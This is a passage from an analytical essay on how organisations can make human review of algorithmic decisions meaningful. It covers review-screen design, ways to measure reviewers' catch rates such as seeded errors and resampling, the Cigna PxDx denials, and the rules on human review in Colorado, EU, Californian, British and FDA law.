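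The county can get more from the same idea by treating the system as one of two independent judges. Berger and colleagues note that statistically combining separate human and AI judgements is often more accurate than using either alone. For instance, Daniel could decide 1,000 claims without seeing the recommendations, and Leila could decide only those where he and the system disagree. If the system is wrong on 6% of claims and Daniel on 10%, as before, and their errors are unrelated, they disagree on 148 claims and are both wrong on 6. If Leila is right on 90% of the disagreements, she gets about 15 wrong, which leaves about 21 wrong decisions in total, compared with 45 under ordinary review of the same recommendations.

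Those figures are optimistic because the disputed claims will be harder than average, and Daniel and the system will sometimes make the same mistake for the same reason. He also has to decide all 1,000 claims in full, which uses up most of the time the system was meant to save. The method therefore suits a small group of risky claims better than it suits everything that arrives.

Some hospitals already ask for a second opinion on difficult samples, and AI could help decide which ones need it. Guo and colleagues estimate that their system could eliminate the second opinion for 68.8% of biopsies and 83.0% of the quick tests done during surgery. Those estimates come from 1,357 patients at one hospital, so they may not hold elsewhere.

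### Letting reviewers disagree

A reviewer who knows that a recommendation is wrong may still accept it if disagreeing is too much trouble. Suppose Daniel, who reviews claims, can accept a recommendation with one click but has to fill in a ten-minute form and find a supervisor to change it. If he acts on doubts about 15 claims a week, the forms alone take two and a half hours, and his manager sees only that he is behind.

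There is less evidence about such penalties than about the order of judgement or citations. Sánchez writes that a clinician who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis, while one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for ignoring available information. If a hospital investigates only rejections of correct recommendations, its doctors will learn that agreeing with the system is safer for them.

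This doesn't mean organisations should encourage people to overrule the system. CORA's physicians missed more right answers by keeping their own wrong ones than by accepting CORA's wrong ones. A target for overrides would be as harmful as a target for agreement, because either would give Daniel a reason to change his decision that has nothing to do with the claim. The ethicist Daniel Sokol, whom Sánchez cites, recommends that clinicians be able to justify both accepting and rejecting a recommendation on grounds other than that the system made it. When the county reviews a mistake, it can apply the same standard by asking what evidence in the file supported Daniel's decision, whether he accepted or rejected the recommendation.

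### A review screen for Ruth's claim

The county could combine these ideas in one screen. Nobody has tested this exact combination, so the county should try it in a supervised pilot before relying on it. Daniel would see this screen only for claims with irregular pay and claims in a few other risky groups, because on routine claims the extra steps would take time and patience and catch few errors.

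When Daniel opens Ruth's claim, he sees the three payslips and her note, but no recommendation. A warning above the payslips shows that one is about 40% higher than the other two. Ordinary code produces this warning whether the system recommends approval or denial, so it doesn't bias him towards either. In the flat-price experiments described earlier, a similar warning largely removed the disadvantage of showing people the formula.

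The screen then shows him two questions: what Ruth's average monthly income is under the regulations, and whether she cares for a disabled relative at home, with "unknown" as a possible answer. The system is most likely to be wrong or give no answer on these points, and answering the questions takes less time than writing a full decision. Daniel reads "arrears" on the third payslip, moves the $500 to the year Ruth earned it, and enters $1,733. He answers "yes" to the second question because of her note.

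The reviewer sees the recommendation only after he has answered, with the system's figure of $1,900 beside his own. The system produced the recommendation before he started, so his answers couldn't have influenced it. The screen highlights the $500 because it accounts for the difference, but keeps the full payslips visible in case the highlighting missed something.

Below the figures, the screen quotes the sentence from the regulations that determines which months back pay belongs to. A bare reference such as "income rules, section 4" would look authoritative without showing Daniel whether the section settles the question. The screen leaves out any paragraph from the system arguing for a denial, because a fluent argument could persuade him without giving him anything new to check.

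It also shows him that the system was wrong on 30% of tested claims with irregular pay. The overall error rate of 6% would be true but misleading here. A green or red confidence signal would be quicker to read, but the county would first have to show that the system's confidence is calibrated on claims like Ruth's.

Daniel can now approve the claim, deny it, contact Ruth or send the file to Leila. The buttons are the same size, the screen selects none of them in advance, and each takes one click. If he wants to change his first answer, the screen asks him to name the fact that changed his mind, because some of CORA's physicians gave up a right answer at this point. He only has to write one line, because many more of the physicians who changed their minds were right to do so.

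If he sends the file to Leila, she starts where he did, with the payslips and the note but without his answers or the recommendation. Neither sees a countdown. The county has planned for an average of 20 minutes a claim and lets them put a claim aside while they wait for Ruth to call back.

A month later, the screen shows Daniel what happened to the claims on which he and the system disagreed. It also shows a few claims on which they agreed and someone else later worked out the answer from scratch. After seeing enough of these, he may learn that the system is usually right about tips but usually wrong about arrears, and that he tends to misread payslips from people paid every four weeks.

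## Measuring whether the review catches errors

Even with a screen like this, the county can't tell from its ordinary records whether Daniel catches mistakes. The log shows that he opened Ruth's claim at 10:14, decided it at 10:31 and signed the decision. It would show the same if he had spent those 17 minutes on a personal call and then signed without comparing the recommendation with the payslips. The county should still keep signatures and timestamps, because they show who is responsible for a decision and when they made it, and the law may require them.

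### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the American health insurer Cigna denies certain claims. Its system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), checks claims against a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses that justify each one. If the diagnosis on a claim doesn't match the list, the claim goes to a doctor on Cigna's staff, who signs the denial. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours of work, compared with 5,000 hours if they had spent a minute on each claim.

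Cigna sent one of the patients, Nick van Terheyden, a letter refusing to pay for a $350 blood test. He could not have learned from the letter that the doctor who signed it had denied about 60,000 claims in one month. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial on appeal. An outside reviewer then found that the test had been medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

In its published reply, Cigna describes PxDx as simple software that matches codes, without algorithms or AI. It says the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. It adds that the check happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and that medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match. In a 2025 court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but didn't give another.

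If the 1.2-second figure is accurate, the doctors couldn't have checked the claims. But a list of matching codes is an explicit rule that may be right most of the time, so we can't infer from the review time how many of the denials were wrong.

The courts haven't settled the matter either. Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd dismissed some of the claims in March 2025 but let others go ahead. Cigna's health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Drozd rejected Cigna's view that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The ruling did not establish what the doctors had done.

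Two named plaintiffs remained after August 2026 (*Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas*, 2026). On October 30, the plaintiffs asked to represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, 2026). Both sides proposed in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna respond in January 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

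### What the override rate can show

The county can sometimes prove from its logs that a review is failing. Suppose 5% of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the caseworkers change 1%. They changed 10 claims, so even if every change was right, they caught at most 10 of the 50 mistakes, or 20%. In general,

catch rate ≤ override rate / error rate

The calculation needs a recent estimate of the system's error rate on the same kind of claims, but nobody has to decide those claims again. Ghanem (2026) recommends the same comparison in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, and argues that someone who never overrides a system known to make errors isn't reviewing it.

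A high override rate doesn't prove that a review is good. If a system makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations and caseworkers change 80 of the recommendations, at least 30 of those changes must be wrongful overrides.

A low rate can also result from something other than inattention. EDPS describes an algorithm that Polish employment offices used from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so. The county should therefore ask its caseworkers what happens when they disagree with the system.

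### What time per case can show

Review times are most useful for identifying approvals that were too fast for the caseworker to have read the file. If nobody can open a claim and read three payslips in under a minute, the county can count the claims that caseworkers approved faster than that. It should look at individual times, because one long phone call can raise the average enough to hide many quick approvals. Long times are weak evidence of careful review, since a file can stay open over lunch.

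Judging reviewers by speed is harmful because it makes those who take time to correct errors look like poor performers. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a medical director who found mistakes in the files that nurses had prepared for her. In one case, a newborn needed an epilepsy evaluation, but the nurse had listed the mother as the patient. Day corrected the file and avoided what would almost certainly have been a denial. She said her bosses didn't want to hear about such mistakes and told her to work faster. According to an excerpt posted by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, Cigna's dashboards allowed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance.

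Robodebt staff had similar incentives. EDPS reports that many issued debt notices without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded issuing more notices.

### What agreement can show

The county could have two caseworkers decide the same claims separately, then examine the claims on which they disagree, since these may point to a careless reviewer or an unclear regulation. How often they agree is less informative, because two people who each accept 97% of recommendations and change the other 3% at random will agree 94% of the time without reading any of the claims.

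Reviewers can also agree because they make the same mistakes. Ghanem uses a formula from research on software reliability that applies here too:

share both miss = (A's average miss rate × B's average miss rate) + covariance

The covariance measures how much two reviewers find the same cases difficult. Suppose half of the system's mistakes are wrong sums and half concern back pay. Daniel and Leila each miss 10% of the wrong sums and 90% of the back-pay mistakes, so each misses 50% overall. If all mistakes were equally difficult and they missed them independently, 25% would get past both reviewers. But if their misses are independent only within each type, 1% of the wrong sums and 81% of the back-pay mistakes get past both, or 41% overall. The difference of 16 percentage points is the covariance, which can't be calculated from the agreement rate alone.

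### Planting known mistakes

A seeded-error test measures the catch rate directly. Suppose a supervisor mixes 40 claims with known mistakes into the queue over three months, and the caseworkers correct 26 of them, or 65%. With only 40 seeded claims, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 50% to 78%. If the caseworkers correct only 20 of another 40 in the next three months, the supervisor can't conclude that they have become worse, because the drop could easily be chance. To measure the catch rate to within 5 percentage points, the county would need about 350 seeded claims, which would take 117 hours to review at 20 minutes each.

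Results for individual caseworkers are even less reliable. If eight caseworkers get five planted errors each, someone whose true catch rate is 65% will catch two or fewer about a quarter of the time, so the supervisor shouldn't discipline anyone over a score that low.

Breaking the results down by type of mistake can be more useful. For example, if the planted errors included 20 wrong income figures and 20 missing entitlements, and the caseworkers corrected 18 of the wrong figures but only 8 of the omissions, the difference is very unlikely to be chance, and the county knows to work on catching omissions.

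The 65% figure applies to real mistakes only if the planted errors resemble them. A supervisor who enters an income of $19,000 instead of $1,900 is testing only whether reviewers are paying attention. Better planted errors copy mistakes the system has actually made, such as a back-pay error on a payslip that says "arrears" in small print.

Caseworkers may also learn to spot the planted claims. The invented claimants might have no earlier correspondence, or their claims might all arrive on a Monday, and colleagues will warn each other. Ghanem recommends keeping test sets confidential and changing them regularly. Planted claims can distort the result even if nobody recognises one. If the system makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 claims, adding 40 planted claims, each with a mistake, triples the number of mistakes in the queue, and people may look harder when they keep finding mistakes. The extra scrutiny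 is good for claimants, but the measured catch rate may then be higher than the rate when no claims are planted.

EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, which airports use to insert fictional weapons and other threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments. Screeners find out at once whether they caught or missed one, so the test images also serve as training.

An airport can insert a picture of a gun into an X-ray image without harming the bag's owner. But if the county put a false recommendation on Ruth's real claim and Daniel missed it, she might be wrongly denied. The county should instead use old files to build test claims for invented people, and have the software block any letter or payment for them. This still slightly disadvantages real claimants, because 40 test claims take about 13 hours that the caseworkers could have spent on real ones.

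### Deciding a sample again

Seeded errors cover only mistakes somebody thought to plant. Finding out how reviewers handle the system's own mistakes requires other people to decide real claims again, without seeing the recommendation or the first decision.

Suppose the caseworkers reviewed 1,000 claims, changed 33 recommendations and accepted 967. Experienced colleagues decide all 33 changed claims again, along with a random 200 of the accepted ones. They find that 24 of the changes were right and that 7 of the 200 accepted recommendations were wrong. That is 3.5%, which suggests about 34 missed mistakes among the 967. The catch rate is then

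24 / (24 + 34) ≈ 41%

Sampling error in the 7 means the catch rate could be between about 26% and 59%. The other 9 changes were wrongful overrides, or about 1% of the correct recommendations. A rate that low is hard to measure with a seeded test, because 40 planted cases with correct recommendations would usually produce no wrongful overrides. The exercise takes about 78 hours.

As with the discard pile in a lawsuit, the estimate is only as good as the people who decide the sample.

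The county can also use the sample to check whether its planted mistakes are as hard to catch as real ones. Ghanem proposes comparing how often a checker misses a system's own mistakes with how often it misses independently planted ones. The county's caseworkers missed 59% of the real mistakes and 35% of the planted ones, a ratio of 1.7. Some of the gap could be chance, but the planted mistakes were probably too easy to catch.

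### Appeals and later outcomes

The county can count appeals at no extra cost, but the people who appeal are not a random sample. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, according to ProPublica's original report. Patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five denials of a different kind, refusals to approve treatment in advance, and won about 80% of the time, according to a congressional committee's chair quoted by ProPublica.

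So at least 16% of those denials didn't stand. The error rate would be 16% if every denial that nobody appealed was right, and 96% if they were all wrong. The true figure is probably far from both ends, since people with strong cases have more reason to appeal, but we can't narrow the range using the appeals. An appeal may also succeed because the patient sent in a missing document, so the reviewer may have decided correctly based on the original file.

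News reports often treat the reversal rate among appealed denials as the error rate for all denials. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* traces a widely shared "90% error rate" for an insurer's algorithm to the complaint in a lawsuit. The complaint alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but also that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The reversals would then amount to fewer than 2 in every 1,000 denials, and the roughly 998 that were not appealed could be right or wrong.

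Later outcomes can reveal mistakes that reviewers and claimants both missed, as interval cancers did in the Swedish screening trial. But outcomes take time to appear, and are often available for only one kind of decision. The county may discover an overpayment at next year's income check, but it is unlikely to hear again from someone it wrongly turned away. If it relies only on outcomes, it may therefore conclude that its caseworkers are too generous.

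### Losing the skill to review

A catch rate can also fall because reviewers forget how to do the work themselves. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises the main evidence from medicine, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced AI that helps doctors find polyps. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

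The study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may explain the result. Zhou points out that it doesn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which could matter a great deal, and that the two groups of patients differed. One difference makes the result look stronger, though, because the later group had more men, who were more likely to have adenomas, and that should have raised detection. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the clinical AI professor Venet Osmani also urged caution about blaming AI alone.

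Little new evidence has appeared since. In an October 2026 review, Sánchez found direct evidence of lost skill in only this one study. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* also calls the evidence scarce. It describes a Norwegian trial that measures how often doctors find polyps of at least 5 mm.

AI might still be worth using even if it erodes some unaided skill. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. But a reviewer's job is to notice what the system got wrong, so the county is paying for that unaided skill. The county can protect the skill by giving each caseworker some claims without a recommendation every week, and measure it by having someone else also decide a few of those claims.

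### The EDPS checklist

The checklist that EDPS published in May 2026 covers many of these measures. It is a self-assessment tool, and EDPS states that it isn't designed as a formal test of legal compliance. Its monitoring measures have very different support:

| Measure | What supports it | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum workload per shift | Experiments in which people leaned more on AI under time pressure | The number of cases, which the checklist doesn't give |
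| Regular planted errors | Airport practice, and the fact that they measure the catch rate directly | How many to plant, and how difficult to make them |
| Sampled decision logs | Ordinary statistics | The sampling rate, for which the checklist suggests 10% as an example |
| Tests without the system | Bainbridge's argument and one observational study | How often to test, and what score is good enough |
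| Authority to halt the system | Failures such as Robodebt, but no experiments | Who has it, and when they should use it |

The 10% example could mislead an organisation that copies it. A sample's precision depends mostly on how many cases it contains and hardly at all on its share of the total. For a small office with 300 decisions a year, 10% is 30 cases, which may contain no mistakes. For the county's 100,000 decisions, it is 10,000 cases, which would take more than 3,300 hours to review. If the log contains only the signature and the time, reading it isn't enough, and somebody has to decide the claim again.

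Under the checklist, operators could stop the whole system without fear of reprisal if they suspected a systemic fault. No experiment shows how much harm this prevents, but the case for it is strong, because otherwise a caseworker can correct only one claim at a time. Ghanem suggests practising a halt and timing it. In doing so, the county might find that only one person can switch the system off and that this person is unavailable.

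### Acting on the results

Before measuring anything, the county should decide how it will respond to each result. If caseworkers miss back-pay mistakes in the queue, the county can check how they decide similar claims without a recommendation. If they get those claims wrong too, they need training. If they get them right, they know the rule but aren't applying it when they see a recommendation, so giving them fewer claims or a better screen will probably help more than more training.

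The sample may also show that reviewers are looking at the wrong claims. If most missed mistakes involve tips and nobody has been sending those claims for review, the county should start sending them. It can make time by no longer reviewing a group of claims in which reviewers rarely change anything and repeated samples find almost no mistakes.

Suspending the system makes sense once caseworkers would make fewer mistakes without it. With a 40% catch rate and 1% wrongful overrides, about 10% of final decisions are wrong when the system's own error rate reaches 15%. Caseworkers working alone are also wrong on 10% of claims, so above a 15% error rate the system adds mistakes. The county shouldn't wait for the error rate to get that high if the mistakes can't be undone. One eviction caused by a faulty rule is reason enough to stop using that rule the same day, while the rest of the system keeps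 running.

The hardest result to act on is that review appears to add nothing. At a 2% error rate, with the costs used earlier, a 65% catch rate saves $65 per claim, and review costs $64. But the seeded test put the catch rate between 50% and 78%, so the result could be anywhere from a $14 loss to a $14 gain per claim. The county needs to test more planted errors before it decides. Ghanem expects that, at high volumes, checking a sample thoroughly catches more errors than approving every item, but presents this as an untested hypothesis.

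Where the law gives people a right to human review, the county has to fix the review rather than remove it. Elsewhere, it can end the review and tell claimants that software made the decision, which is more honest than sending them a decision signed by someone who didn't read the file. It should still have people decide a random sample of claims from scratch to detect any rise in the system's error rate, because at a 10% error rate the same review would gain $265 a claim.

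## What the law requires of human review

Whether Ruth has a legal right to have a person check her denial depends on where she lives and who denied her. Lawmakers use human review for different purposes. Under the EU's main privacy law, a company can avoid the limits on automated decisions by having a person actually make the decision. Colorado lets a system decide first, then gives the person affected a human review. The EU's AI Act requires companies to build certain systems so that people can oversee them. In the United States, medical software can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if a doctor can check its recommendations.

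### Colorado's definition of a review

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines a proper review in some detail. It replaces a 2024 AI law that never took effect. The governor signed the bill on May 14, 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary page, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

The Act covers software that processes personal data and computes an output that someone uses in a decision about hiring, housing, lending, education, insurance, health care or public benefits. The output can come from an explicit rule or an opaque model. The output must "materially influence" the decision, which means it is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome.

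In a meaningful human review, the reviewer has the authority to approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained, must consider the relevant primary evidence available, and must not "default to the system output". The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose, its main limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it. The company doesn't have to reveal source code or other trade secrets.

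Under this definition, a glance at the screen would not be enough. Daniel would have to open the payslips, because they are the primary evidence, and he would need to know that the system averages three of them. But he could do all this and still uphold the denial if he had never learned how the regulations treat back pay. The definition also assumes that somebody can name the principal factors. For an opaque model, the list may come from a tool such as SHAP, which can mislead the reviewer as described earlier.

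Ruth couldn't use this law against her county. It covers decisions about public benefits, but Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Law considers state and local governments exempt. She could use it against a private landlord who turned her down after seeing a tenant-screening score. The Act also exempts most organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, except when they act as employers, so it probably wouldn't apply to a case like Cigna's.

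The law does not require human review before a decision. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the system's role and how to request a review. According to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), the state's rules then give the company 10 days to confirm a request and 45 days to complete the review, in which AI "may not assist". A job applicant who requests a review on the day the explanation arrives could wait 75 days from the rejection, and by then someone else may have the job.

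The right to a review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". National Law Review (2026) lists the factors in the rules, including the possible harm to the person, the review's cost and technical feasibility, and whether qualified staff are available. A company that refuses a review must support its refusal with specific evidence. Without this requirement, the exception could undermine the right, because a company that uses software to decide a million applications for a few cents each could call almost any human review too expensive.

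### Proving that a score didn't matter

These rules, which the Department of Law adopted on November 19, 2026, also settle how to tell whether an output influenced a decision. Staney, a recruiting consultant, quotes the provision that matters most to employers, under which the state presumes that a system's rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person influenced the decision if the employer looked at it before or while deciding. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out that Colorado has no general exemption for outputs that a person reviews.

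The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided had the time, authority and expertise to analyse substantial information other than the output, and did so independently. It can also show that it made a decision that went against the output.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list.

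The presumption fits the experiments on reliance. The pathology experts described earlier tended to move towards the AI's estimates, so it is reasonable to assume that a score has some effect on people who see it. The presumption also places the burden correctly, since a rejected applicant cannot know what the manager read.

However, the same experiments weaken the rebuttal, because a manager can interview every candidate and still rate the high scorers more favorably. A ranking that the manager wrote down before seeing any scores would be better evidence. Overrides are even weaker evidence than interviews, because an employer could produce them by arbitrarily rejecting a few top-ranked candidates.

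An employer that rebuts the presumption has shown only that the Act doesn't cover its use of the tool for that decision, not that the decision was right or free of discrimination. It no longer owes the applicant an explanation or a second review under the Act, which is fair if the first review was careful.

### Tools that only summarise

Colorado's Act exempts tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. A separate provision exempts using a system to summarise or organise information if the system doesn't also produce a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome.

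The exemption exists for a good reason, because without it a landlord who used software to translate a letter might owe the applicant a notice. But summaries often omit something important, and the exemption treats them as safer than they are. Suppose a landlord has one tool score Ruth's application and another summarise her references, and the summary leaves out a note that she paid off her old arrears. The Act applies to the score. If the landlord uses only the summary, Ruth may never learn that software was involved, although she could lose the flat because of the missing note.

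The exemption may be narrower than it looks. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) interprets the rules as covering output that filters, organises or narrows the information a decision-maker considers. Every summary narrows information, so a company that bases important decisions on AI summaries can't be sure it is exempt. It has good reason to check the summaries against the originals whether or not it is.

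### A start date without enforcement

The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the state can't enforce it yet. The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 law in April 2026, and the US government moved to join the case on xAI's side. National Law Review's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) quotes the resulting court order, which bars the attorney general from enforcing the 2024 law, or any law that replaces it, until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction.

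xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to make that request. If the period began on November 19, it ends on December 17. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) notes that xAI may not file at all. The rules themselves become final 20 days after publication, which hadn't happened by early December.

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, because it gives individuals no new right to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the department would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time employee. That person would have little time to check whether human reviews across the state are genuine.

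### Solely automated decisions in the European Union

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

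Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a signature were enough to make a decision human, companies could avoid the article by having an employee sign off on the system's output. In joint guidelines from 2018, European data protection regulators said that a token gesture doesn't count as human review. They expect the reviewer to consider all the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The company has to be able to demonstrate that it complies.

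In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on another way of avoiding the article. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score for a woman who wanted a loan, and the bank refused her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bank would have been unable to explain the score to the woman, and SCHUFA would not have been required to.

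The court didn't set a percentage for "strongly". The German court that had referred the case found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. An organisation can use its own logs to calculate how often a recommendation to refuse leads to a refusal. If the county's system recommends 100 denials and caseworkers deny 98 of those claims, a European court might well conclude that the caseworkers draw strongly on the system. It could reach that conclusion even if all 98 denials were right, because the legal test concerns the system's influence, not its accuracy.

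In February 2025, the court ruled in Dun & Bradstreet Austria on what people can find out about such a decision. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not meet this requirement, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

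Such an explanation would help Ruth with one of her two problems. If the county told her that she would have qualified with an average income $100 lower, she would probably look at her payslips and find the back pay. The explanation wouldn't tell her about the carer's supplement.

### Oversight in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. An overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

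The article also names automation bias, and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Awareness probably isn't enough, as the Pakistani trial with AI-trained physicians suggests. A maker could satisfy a weak reading of the article by putting a warning in the manual, but designing the screen so that reviewers give their own answer before seeing the system's would probably reduce over-reliance more.

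For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list, the Act generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate verification keeps the second person from deferring to the first.

A system on the Act's high-risk list can be exempt from the duties if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the decision, unless it profiles people. The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A European version of Robodebt's income averaging could therefore fall outside Article 14, although Article 22 of the GDPR would apply if no person had a real part in the decision.

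None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### California and Britain

California's new privacy rules also start on January 1, 2027, and they give companies the opposite incentive from Colorado's. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the rules apply only if a system makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it and any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A company that can show all this is outside the rules. Otherwise, it generally has to let people opt out or appeal to a human. Smaller companies are exempt, whereas Colorado's Act has no size limit.

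California has a separate law on disciplining and firing workers, the No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely primarily on one, a person must first corroborate its output with other material, such as work samples, personnel records or witness interviews. Employers can't use an output that the reviewer fails to corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. Afterwards, the worker gets a written notice.

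SB 947's requirement is stronger than a right to override. Amazon told The Verge in 2019 that warehouse supervisors could override automatic productivity warnings, but at one site with 2,500 full-time workers, about 300 had lost their jobs for inefficiency in just over a year. Nobody outside the company could tell how often a supervisor had looked into the reasons. Under SB 947, someone would have to find other evidence against each worker. The word "incomplete" is also useful because it covers a report that counts a worker's idle minutes but omits that the conveyor belt had broken down.

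Still, a reviewer whose task is to corroborate may look mainly for evidence that supports the dismissal. The penalties are small, at up to $500 per violation, and workers can't sue under the law. If a proper check takes two hours at $45 an hour, it costs $90, so an employer that cared only about the penalty would save money on average by skipping the check whenever the chance of paying $500 was below 18%.

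Britain replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Organisations have more freedom to make such decisions than in the EU, except with sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about these decisions and let them obtain human intervention and contest the result. Under the UK regulator's guidance on AI, much of which predates the change, human involvement requires reviewers to take an active part, have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation, and weigh it against all the available data and any additional factors.

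### When a clinician can check the basis

Whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software depends partly on whether clinicians can review its recommendations. Under a 2016 law, software that supports clinicians' decisions isn't a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. Another is that the software doesn't analyse medical images, so a mammography system is a device even if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations.

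The FDA updated its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It recommends that the software give clinicians a plain-language account of its logic, the data and studies behind it, and any important patient information that is missing. In an emergency, a clinician is unlikely to have time to review any of this, so a sepsis alarm would probably not meet the conditions. The FDA also no longer intends to enforce the device rules merely because software offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

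The test concerns what a clinician could check, and many clinicians won't check everything they could. The physicians who used CORA, for example, could read the passages it cited but still accepted many of its wrong answers. Passing the test also has larger consequences here than under the privacy laws, because the maker can then sell the software without the FDA examining it first. The FDA's examination is replaced by a clinician's review that may not happen.

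### Remedy or paperwork

Supporters of these laws argue that people need a way to challenge a machine's decision. Cigna's Medicare Advantage patients usually won when they appealed a refusal to approve treatment in advance, but most refusals went unchallenged. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, commented on Colorado's draft rules in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. Thornhill argues that people can use a right to review only if they can identify the grounds of the decision and investigate what may be wrong, and asked for reasons specific to each decision and records of what the reviewer considered.

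It also matters who does the review. None of the laws described here generally guarantees a reviewer from outside the organisation, and in Colorado the company picks the reviewer. In Nick van Terheyden's case, it took someone outside Cigna to reverse the denial, though one case proves little.

Business groups object to the burden. CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, argued that Colorado's threshold is far lower than California's and could discourage useful tools. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the October draft went beyond the statute, that the state had published no cost estimate, and that businesses needed at least a year to prepare.

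The time an employer spends on reviews depends mostly on how many people ask for one. Suppose an employer rejects 390 of 400 applicants and each review takes 20 minutes. If one in twenty rejected applicants asks, the employer needs about 6.5 hours, which is too little to justify giving up a useful tool. If half ask, it needs 65 hours. A small charity could then rely on the commercial-reasonableness exception, though it would have to document its reasons. The objection about timing is stronger, because the state adopted the rules only six weeks before the Act's start date.

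The criticism that such laws reward paperwork is harder to answer. As Green argued, a requirement for human oversight can make a flawed tool look legitimate. The duties differ in what an organisation must be able to show:

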